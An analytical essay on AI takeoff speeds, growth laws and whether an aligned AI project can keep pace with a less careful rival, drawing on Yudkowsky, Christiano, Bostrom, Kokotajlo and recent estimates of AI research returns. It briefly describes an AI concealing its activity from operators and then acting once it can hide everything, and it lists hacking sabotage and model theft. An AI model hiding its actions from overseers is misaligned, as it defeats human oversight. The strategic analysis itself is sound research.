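Exponential growth can also be very slow. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that productivity in developed countries rose by about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, 1,000-fold growth would take more than nine centuries, and a country growing 5% more slowly would again end with 71% of the faster country's productivity.

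The size of the gap depends heavily on how much growth occurs. When the rival has grown tenfold, an aligned project that is 5% slower has 89% of the rival's capability under exponential growth and 69% under hyperbolic growth. When the rival has grown a millionfold, the figures are 50% and 0.002%. A slow takeoff with a lot of growth can therefore leave the aligned project further behind than a fast one that soon stops.

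Under exponential growth, the aligned project's capability halves relative to its rival's for every 20 doublings of the rival's capability. Forethought says output has doubled about every 30 years in recent history, and at that rate the halving takes about 600 years. In an economy that doubled every month, the fastest rate in Hanson's prediction, it would take 20 months.

*The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) claims that an oligopoly can bear an alignment tax but a competitive equilibrium cannot, and expects a slow takeoff to end in almost certain doom in the long run. In the arithmetic here, though, a project with 71% of its rival's capability still exists and is still growing. Competition would drive it out only if this modest shortfall made it lose customers, investment or computers. The projects in these models are isolated and don't compete for any of those, so the models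 can't show whether that would happen.

### What the percentages measure

Whether 71% is a serious disadvantage depends on what *x* measures. If it is the number of AI researchers, the aligned project has 71 for every 100 of its rival's. If it is computing power, the loss in performance may be smaller. Yudkowsky notes that chess programs seem to gain about the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. A program with 71% of its rival's computing power would therefore trail by about half the points that one doubling adds. With 2%, it would trail by the points that five to six doublings add.

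A lead measured in clock time does not have this ambiguity, because a three-day lead is the same whether we measure capability in chess ratings or numbers of researchers. But we can't tell from the length of the lead how much stronger the leader is, since that depends on what the leader can do with its extra capability.

The capability gap also depends on whether progress is smooth or comes in steps. Ord points out that building a new AI system takes time, so capability may jump from one generation to the next and stay level in between. Suppose the rival produces ten generations in 24 months, each twice as capable as the last, and the aligned project produces the same generations 5% more slowly. When the rival finishes its tenth, the aligned project has completed only nine and has 50% of the rival's capability, not the 71% that smooth growth would give it. But for about three quarters of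 the 24 months, both projects have the same generation and are equally capable. They might therefore be level if the contest is decided on an arbitrary day, but might not be if it is decided just after the rival releases a new generation.

If each generation takes a fixed time to produce, growth also can't become infinite in a finite time, because only finitely many generations fit into any period. Ord shows that infinite growth would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero. Even with a fixed generation time, though, growth can be faster than exponential if each jump is proportionally larger than the last, and being one generation behind then matters more and more.

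### A three-month delay

Now suppose the aligned project works as fast as its rival but starts three months late. Yudkowsky suggests this might happen because a careful project may want its AI to prove that each change to its own code preserves important properties of its design. The AI must be quite good at computer science to do that, so the project has to delay certain kinds of self-improvement. He called this delay a significant handicap, even for a project with more hardware or smarter researchers. The project might shorten it by showing that a whole class of improvements can't cause catastrophic errors.

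An aligned project that starts three months late is where its rival was three months earlier. With exponential growth, it is behind by the number of doublings that fit into those three months. If the rival doubles its capability ten times in 24 months, each doubling takes 2.4 months, so the aligned project is 1.25 doublings behind and ends with 2^(−1.25), or about 42%, of its rival's capability. If the same ten doublings take two months, the rival finishes a month before the aligned project starts. If they take ten years, the aligned project is only a quarter of a doubling behind and ends with about 84% of its rival's capability.

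*The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France. When the riders go downhill, the same gap in seconds becomes a growing gap in metres, even if they all pedal equally hard, and the gap in metres is wider on a steeper hill.

Forethought calculated whether one company could outgrow the world economy, and the result depends heavily on how fast the company's capital grows. The company starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines and a nine-month lead, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubles once a year, which Forethought considers more likely soon after AI reaches human level, it reaches about $1.7 trillion.

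Under exponential growth, a project that is three months late and at 42% stays at 42% as long as both projects keep doubling at that pace, whereas a project that is 5% slower keeps falling further behind. The two disadvantages are equal in a five-year takeoff, because 5% of 60 months is three months. The three-month delay is worse only if the takeoff is shorter than that.

Under hyperbolic growth, even a short delay leaves a project far behind. In the sharply local takeoff that Yudkowsky sketches, the nearest competitor starts only seven days behind, but a late surge in the leader's capability makes the gap very large. The same happens in a hyperbolic takeoff lasting two months. When the leader has grown 1,000-fold, a project seven days behind has less than 1% of the leader's capability. With exponential growth over the same two months, it would have 45%.

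The timing of a pause can also matter. In the 24-month exponential takeoff, a three-month pause leaves the aligned project with 42% of its rival's final capability, whether it comes at the start or in the middle, as long as it ends before the rival finishes. In the two-month takeoff, a pause at the start leaves the aligned project with 0.1%, while a pause after nine of the ten doublings leaves it with half.

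A project may also repeat its safety test for every generation. If each test takes a week and each generation takes 73 days, as in the example of ten generations in 24 months, testing lengthens each generation by about 10%. If ten generations fit into two months, each takes six days, and testing more than doubles that time. When the rival finishes, the aligned project has completed four generations and has 1.6% of the rival's capability. A repeated test therefore behaves like a proportional gap that widens as takeoff becomes faster. The aligned project can keep the gap small only if its testing speeds up along with its research.

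### The two intuitions in one table

In this section, "snowball" refers to the intuition that speed turns a small lead into total victory, and "erosion" refers to the intuition that long competition wears down careful projects. The percentages in the table are the aligned project's capability relative to its rival's when the rival has grown about 1,000-fold. The word after each percentage is the intuition that the result supports.

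| Disadvantage | Growth law | Two-month takeoff | 24-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% slower | Constant additions | 95%, neither | 95%, neither | 95%, neither |
| 5% slower | Exponential | 71%, mild erosion | 71%, mild erosion | 71%, mild erosion |
| 5% slower | Hyperbolic | 2%, snowball | 2%, snowball | 2%, snowball |
| Three months late | Constant additions | 0.1% (not started), snowball | 88%, neither | 98%, neither |
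| Three months late | Exponential | 0.1% (not started), snowball | 42%, partial snowball | 84%, neither |
| Three months late | Hyperbolic | 0.1% (not started), snowball | 0.8%, snowball | 4%, snowball |

The snowball intuition is right about delays. A project that is three months late always does worse when takeoff is faster, and it misses a two-month takeoff entirely under any growth law. But when a project is 5% slower, its fate depends on the growth law rather than the speed of takeoff. It falls hopelessly behind under hyperbolic growth, even if takeoff lasts ten years, and stays in contention under exponential growth, even if takeoff lasts two months. People may confuse hyperbolic growth with fast takeoff because strong returns to reinvestment tend to produce both.

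The aligned project's position erodes only if it grows more slowly than its competitors throughout the process. A slow takeoff makes the erosion worse only by allowing more total growth or by giving competitors time to take resources from each other.

### What happens when capability reaches a limit

None of these growth laws can hold forever. Ord doubts that anyone who works with formulas that reach infinity believes the real quantity will. They expect growth to follow such a formula for a while and then level off, just as exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The formula can still fit well over a very large range of capabilities, so a distant limit does little to help a project that is falling behind.

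A nearby limit helps more, because it can stop hyperbolic growth before most of the gap has opened. If capability can rise only tenfold, a project that is 5% slower never falls below 69% of its rival's capability. If it can rise 100-fold, the slower project falls as low as 17%.

The approach to the limit matters too. Suppose that growth starts out exponential but slows smoothly as capability nears 1,000 times its starting level:

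*dx/dt = cx(1 − x/1,000)*

The aligned project then falls to about 80% of its rival's capability when the rival is roughly a fifth of the way to the limit. After that the gap narrows, and when the rival reaches 99% of the limit, the aligned project has 99% of the rival's capability.

If the rival instead stops abruptly at the limit, the aligned project gets there after its usual delay. For a project that is 5% slower, the delay is 38 days if takeoff lasts 24 months and 3 days if it lasts two months. Even under hyperbolic growth, the project goes from 2% of the rival's level to 100% in that time. A rival that wants to turn its lead into lasting power has to do so before the aligned project catches up. Three days is very little time to build factories, but it may be enough to attack the aligned project's computers, depending on how well they are defended.

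The rival could also use the interval to take resources that nobody owns yet. In a scenario from Forethought, the United States reaches 90% of world output because it is far ahead in technology, then loses its lead when it hits the limits of technology and other countries catch up. But if it has claimed the energy and materials of the solar system in the meantime, it keeps those resources after the others catch up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country's resources on Earth would be small by comparison. The same reasoning would largely apply to an AI project with the power to make such a claim.

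Catching up also requires the aligned project to have the same limit on its capabilities as its rival. If it rules out some of the most capable designs because nobody can make them safe, its capabilities level off below its rival's and stay there. Similarly, if its systems will always need 10% more computing power for every task, it gets 9% less work out of the same computers, even after both projects have discovered everything there is to discover.

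## How fast takeoff might be, and why people disagree

The growth law determines how far a 5% slowdown sets back an aligned project, and the effect of a three-month delay also depends on the pace of takeoff. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so early arguments about its speed relied on analogies with older technologies and human evolution. More recently, researchers have tried to answer the question using data on AI research itself.

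### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He adds that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would bring. For example, AI would make 50% annual growth in the world economy possible before 100%, and he expected years, not months or decades, to pass between the two.

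This is the reasoning behind his test of whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. He chose world output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He thought the pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

A takeoff that passes this test may not feel slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output. Together with ordinary human growth, this more than doubles the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every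 year instead, the economy grows by only about half, plus ordinary growth, in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a passage-by-passage response to Christiano's essay in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that every invention has precursors but denied that they must matter. He pointed out that the first nuclear pile almost sustained a chain reaction an hour before it did, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% more slowly than the final one.

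One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that the world contains thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave well and wait. One that can hide everything may be only slightly more capable, but it can act, so its effects are completely different. Another reason was that institutions absorb technology slowly. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and production take up most of the time. He therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI could bypass the institutions, and he thought that AI would probably kill everyone.

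Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, which he said have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly, because developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a few genetic changes had produced competence in many fields at once, so AI designers might come across a similar jump.

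The chimpanzee example shows that such jumps are possible, but it is weak evidence on whether developers will reach one before they have built less general systems that are already valuable. On that question events have favored Christiano, because language models became a large business well before they could do everything a human can. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's measured contribution to economic output is still small relative to its capabilities. In a survey it cites of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That fits Yudkowsky's point about institutions. World output may be a poor measure of takeoff, because a more powerful generation of AI could arrive before firms have adopted the last one.

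### What each view means for an aligned project

If Yudkowsky is right, an aligned project has few serious rivals, because weak systems earn too little to draw many competitors into building the decisive one. But the project gets little warning. It can't tell from its revenue how close it is to the threshold, and it can't fully test its safety methods on weaker systems that don't yet behave dangerously. A month-long precaution might make it lose the contest. On the other hand, its AI only has to be capable enough to stop anyone from building an unaligned one, and the AI's opponents are human.

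In Christiano's view, many companies have systems nearly as good as the leader's, and the economy already depends on them. The aligned project can practice on those systems, and governments have time to understand what is happening, though Christiano warned that this might mean only a few years of very rapid change. A month's delay matters less than it would in a fast takeoff. But the project's AI has to compete with unaligned systems other companies have already deployed, so a 10% higher running cost could hurt it year after year.

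Many positions lie between these two. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined the speed of takeoff by AI capabilities instead of economic growth. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated how much more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for the quality of the software that uses it) this would require. The dispute about precursors then becomes a question of how quickly AI developers' research can produce the improvements they need once AI is helping them.

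### Do returns to research exceed one?

Suppose AI systems do all AI research but the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, which then find further improvements. If this loop makes progress faster and faster, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

Whether AI progress accelerates once research is fully automated depends on the *returns to research effort*, usually written *r*. If research effort keeps doubling at a steady pace, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that full automation could produce rapid and potentially hyperbolic growth if *r* is above 1, but that progress gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

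In terms of the exponents *λ* (crowding among researchers) and *φ* (the effect of earlier discoveries) in Jones's equation,

*r = λ / (1 − φ)*

If *λ* is 0.7 and *φ* is 0.5, *r* is 1.4 and growth accelerates. If *φ* is 0 instead, *r* is 0.7 and growth slows. If *φ* is less than 1, *r* is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent *α* is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated these returns in 2025 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and found that software had probably improved faster, which would put *r* above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI research could create dramatically more capable ones within months, even without new chips.

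The comparison may give researchers too much credit, because their computing power was growing too. If some of the progress came from larger experiments, the return to researchers alone is lower. According to a summary of *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a post by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models put substantial probability on values of *r* above 1, but they rest on weak data and on models that leave out important features of AI research. Ho and Whitfill think targeted experiments would help more than further analysis of the same data.

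How far an explosion could go is even less certain. Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated the limits to software from interviews in which people guessed how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, Davidson agreed and accepted that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

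Software is also only one of the feedback loops that might drive takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, add one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps manufacture more of them. They estimate that AI could gain 20 to 30 orders of magnitude in effective compute before it reaches physical limits. An explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also relied on factories would involve many countries and industries. The second kind would start more gradually but could still become very fast.

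### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad and other critics doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, partly because of diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have documented this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

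*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time despite diminishing returns, if the amount of work done per month grows faster than the work each improvement takes. Writing, printing and digital networks helped earlier researchers in this way by letting more people work in parallel and reducing how often they repeated what others had done. When *r* is above 1, the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty. The objection from diminishing returns therefore amounts to a claim that *r* is below 1, and Eth and Davidson's estimate already takes diminishing returns into account.

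Bottlenecks are a separate problem because they can make *r* fall during takeoff even if it starts above 1. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work, and only 10% for the final training of models. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

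How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the objection holds only if the two are *gross complements*, meaning roughly that a shortage of one severely limits what more of the other can achieve. If better researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the loop can continue. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily one can replace the other from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

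The loop can also stall because AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to almost nothing, total efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It would look like the beginning of an explosion until the unimproved process used nearly all the computing power.

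Some software improvements may work only on a large scale. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the computing power for training and *C* is the resulting capability:

*C = min(A, T) × T*

Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more computing power. Past progress seems to have favored large training runs, but that might be because developers expected to have more chips each year and looked for algorithms that would use them. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for different ones.

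Time is another constraint, because training a new generation can take months no matter how many AI researchers are available. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also let training and experiments use less compute, so a developer could keep shortening each round. But in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. None of these obstacles clearly rules out an explosion, but each could slow growth enough that it is no longer hyperbolic.

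### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Cunningham and colleagues set out a condition for what they call a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or more chips. They multiply three quantities, and the condition holds if the product is greater than 1:

*(returns to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1*

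They set the returns to research at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

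They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three quantities then gives 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require.

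The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean a gain of only 2% to 4% per point. Labor is also only one input to research. If researchers account for a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

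Other plausible changes push the result in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doubtful help to very useful. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be above the 15% threshold. The threshold might also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use in their calculation, a 2026 estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns to research would be about 2.1, which would lower the threshold to 7% per point.

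The laboratories publish other signs of acceleration, all self-reported. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. It also judged the research decisions of its model Claude Mythos Preview better than those of human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds them valuable. It also means research effort is growing much faster than before, so if discoveries haven't sped up to match, the returns to that effort have fallen.

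METR got less favorable results when it had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers compete to set records. Each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labor. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was only one run on one task, but it fits the suspicion that AI quickly exhausts the easy ideas, whereas the laboratories' figures mostly measure how much work AI does.

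Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the lower ones, because AI could do all the research and still run into diminishing returns.

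Research could also speed up before the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. The loop requires only the narrow ones. The researchers think an acceleration confined to tasks with easily checked results is more likely in the near term. AI might then improve dramatically inside a laboratory while the economy outside grew normally, as Yudkowsky expected, even if progress inside was as continuous as Christiano expects.

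### The growth law that fits best

The table converts these estimates into the exponent *α*, where 1 is exponential growth and 2 is the hyperbolic case, assuming that *λ* is 0.7 and the number of chips is fixed. The last column shows how a project that is 5% slower compares with its rival when the rival's software has become 1,000 times as efficient.

The rows on full automation use a formula from Cunningham and colleagues. In this formula, an extra point of capability raises research effort by 15% to 30% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers rather than to experiments.

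| Assumption | Product (above 1 means acceleration) | *α* | Slower project's software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate, software improving threefold a year | 0.56 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Same, software improving tenfold a year | 1.18 | 1.06 | 66% |
| Full automation, half of spending on experiments | 0.49 to 0.98 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 72% to 88% |
| Full automation, no spending on experiments | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.98 to 1.67 | 7% to 72% |

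Current evidence favors exponential or slightly slower growth, excluding the effect of adding more chips and people. Nothing measured so far comes close to hyperbolic growth. After full automation, the disadvantage to value-aligned projects could be anywhere from mild to crushing, depending mainly on how much AI researchers need experiments. The 15% to 30% range combines two older studies of different tasks. The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that more capable AI brings in, which pay for more chips. The case for exponential growth is therefore moderately good for today's AI but weak for a takeoff.

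Exponential growth can still be very fast. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to outnumber leading human researchers by orders of magnitude, which would speed up progress even if it never accelerated again. At today's rate, software efficiency triples each year, so a project three months behind has 76% of its rival's efficiency. If automation made progress ten times as fast, the same three-month lag would leave it with 6%.

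## Whether a head start lasts through takeoff

A project that is three months behind today may not stay three months behind once progress speeds up. Projects learn from each other, and if discoveries spread, faster progress can help a follower catch up sooner.

### The length of takeoff and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the usual lag between the first project to master a technology and the second. If takeoff lasts days or weeks and the lag is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects very probably go through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thought either outcome was possible. He estimated the lag from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

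| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 months |

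All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, as Bostrom defined them. But six races between two governments are a small sample, and part of the lag in getting a bomb is the time it takes to build reactors or enrichment plants. The followers also had help. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949 even though its spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and that Britain did not test one until 1952 even though it had taken part in the project. They argue that a rival a few months behind in an intelligence explosion could be many generations of technology behind.

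Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might resemble AI more closely, because nobody has to build a factory to use them. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets strangers exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers knew two of its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics discovered the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978, so the British lead lasted only a few years.

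Lags have shortened over the centuries (China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years), but Bostrom doubted they would disappear. A rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. In Grace's online reading group on the book, one reader asked why a follower with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the follower might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might not suit its hardware.

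Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. In one of Bostrom's examples, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months early. Each project takes nine months to reach the *crossover*, where its AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than all the humans and other systems working on it. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

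Grace pointed out that in the months before the crossover, while most of a system's improvement still comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast as the system is. So a leader can pull far ahead only once it makes most of its progress by itself.

### Kokotajlo's case for a lasting lead

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff, even though no single country came to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution.

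He began with the claim that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If that is right, a 30-year lead was enough for domination in the industrial era. When progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it fit into 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

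Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project can pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project either publishes its discoveries or hoards them, and can use its own hoard plus everything that is public. Suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, the leader hoards 100 more, and 20 rivals hoard 50 each. Together the rivals hoard ten times as many discoveries as the leader, but each rival can use only 1,050, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more discoveries makes research faster, the leader's hoard also grows faster than any rival's.

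This works only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times as common, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. He also doubted that the leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive, since the AI company DeepMind had gone years without a profit, costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in takeoff, with one of them a year ahead of the next, and that leaks and sales might halve its lead by the middle of takeoff.

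He compared those remaining six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50 years. Six months amounts to 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so his scenario supports his conclusion only in the upper part of Christiano's range.

### Two cars on a ramp

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that his more serious mistake was confusing a lead measured in hoarded discoveries with a lead measured in time.

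If two otherwise identical AI projects make all their own discoveries, the leader's advantage in capability grows during takeoff while its lead in time stays fixed. Similarly, when two identical cars accelerate up a highway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

If 90% of the leader's progress comes from discoveries everyone can use, then in Kokotajlo's comparison a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies most of their acceleration. The distance between them grows only a little, and both cars are soon going much faster, so the second car needs far less time to cover that distance.

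For example, suppose both projects make about 100 discoveries a month and the leader is 300 ahead, which is a three-month lead. If both projects then speed up to 1,000 a month and the leader is still 300 ahead, its lead shrinks to nine days. To stay three months ahead, it would need a lead of 3,000 discoveries.

The leader's hoard does grow somewhat in the meantime. Shared discoveries add the same amount to both projects, so only the leader's own work widens the difference between them. Let *s* be the share of the leader's progress that comes from its own work, and let the general pace rise by a factor of *S*. If growth is exponential and the lead is small compared with everything discovered so far, then roughly

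*lead in discoveries: multiplied by S^s*

*lead in clock time: multiplied by S^(s − 1)*

The table applies this to a lead that starts at three months, or 90 days.

| Leader's own share of its progress | Lead in discoveries, pace up 10-fold | Lead in time, pace up 10-fold | Lead in discoveries, pace up 100-fold | Lead in time, pace up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times as large | 90 days | 100 times as large | 90 days |
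| 50% | 3.2 times | 28 days | 10 times | 9 days |
| 30% | 2.0 times | 18 days | 4.0 times | 3.6 days |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 11 days | 1.6 times | 1.4 days |

A lead can therefore grow in number of discoveries while shrinking in days. It also shrinks as a percentage of the leader's discoveries. If 90% of the leader's progress is shared, a follower that starts with 76% of the leader's discoveries has about 97% of them after the pace has risen tenfold.

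The table also shows how much Kokotajlo's original argument requires. Suppose the leader starts three years ahead, measured at the pace of progress before takeoff, and needs a lead of 30 years at that same pace. Its lead in discoveries has to grow tenfold. For that to happen, the leader has to make half of its progress by itself if the pace rises 100-fold, and all of it if the pace rises tenfold. Kokotajlo concluded that for a project that produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

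He still thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The formula gives this limited support, since a 30% share multiplies the lead by only four when the pace rises 100-fold. But the formula holds the share constant. A company whose AI takes over more and more of its research might start at 30% and end near 100%, as Bostrom's crossover describes.

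### A 5% slowdown when discoveries spread

Sharing changes the prospects of a slower project even more than those of a late one. Suppose that the aligned project again works 5% more slowly than its rival, but that a share *p* of the rival's progress comes from discoveries that both projects can use. If *x* is the rival's capability, *y* the aligned project's and *f* the growth law, then

*dy/dt = p f(x) + 0.95 (1 − p) f(y)*

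The first term is the aligned project's gain from shared discoveries. The second is its gain from its own discoveries, which it makes 5% more slowly than the rival would with the same capability. The table shows the aligned project's capability as a percentage of its rival's after the rival's capability has grown 1,000-fold.

| Share of the rival's progress open to both | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
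|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% |

Sharing discoveries helps the follower most under hyperbolic growth, because shared discoveries arrive at the leader's pace however far behind the follower is. If half of the rival's progress is open to both projects, most of the damage disappears.

These figures assume that the aligned project can use every shared discovery at once. If it has to check each one or adapt it to a safer design, the 5% applies to shared discoveries too, and with 90% sharing it ends at 94% instead of 99%. That is still a small disadvantage. A worse problem is that a follower may become unable to use shared discoveries at all. Bostrom warned that a project that falls too far behind may not understand the leader's advances, or may lack the technology they depend on. An aligned project that far behind would drop towards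 the first row of the table.

### What lengthens and shortens a lead

Whether discoveries spread fast enough depends on the channel. Some channels run on computers and may speed up along with AI research, while others depend on people changing jobs, signing contracts or passing laws.

| | May speed up with AI | Stays close to human pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthens the lead | Using the best models privately for research; AI that guards secrets; sabotage of rivals by hacking | Attracting investors and staff; winning customers whose data improve the product; lobbying for rules that hamper competitors |
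| Shortens the lead | Reading published work; rediscovery; copying a model's outputs; theft by hacking | Hiring the leader's staff; human informants; licensing deals; antitrust cases, taxes and nationalisation |

The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists lost sales among the things that could shorten a lead, because a project that keeps its discoveries secret may fall behind one that sells them and reinvests the money. The faster the economy grows, the sooner this happens. An investor who could fund the leading project single-handedly one year might be too small to do so two years later. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the companies that do sell and spending the money on a secret project.

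A developer can compromise by selling access to a model without releasing the model itself. But a competitor can buy access and train its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page covers whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can keep up with the leaders this way. Distillation runs at machine speed, but a developer can prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use and giving up the revenue from selling access.

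A thief who copies the leader's finished model catches up to that model at once, whether the lead was three weeks or three years. But the thief needs enough chips to run it, and the leader keeps advancing afterwards. How much theft matters depends on how many thefts happen during takeoff. If thieves succeed about once a year on average, the chance of at least one success is 86% in a 24-month takeoff but only 15% in a two-month one. AI could raise that rate by making hacking easier, or lower it by improving defences.

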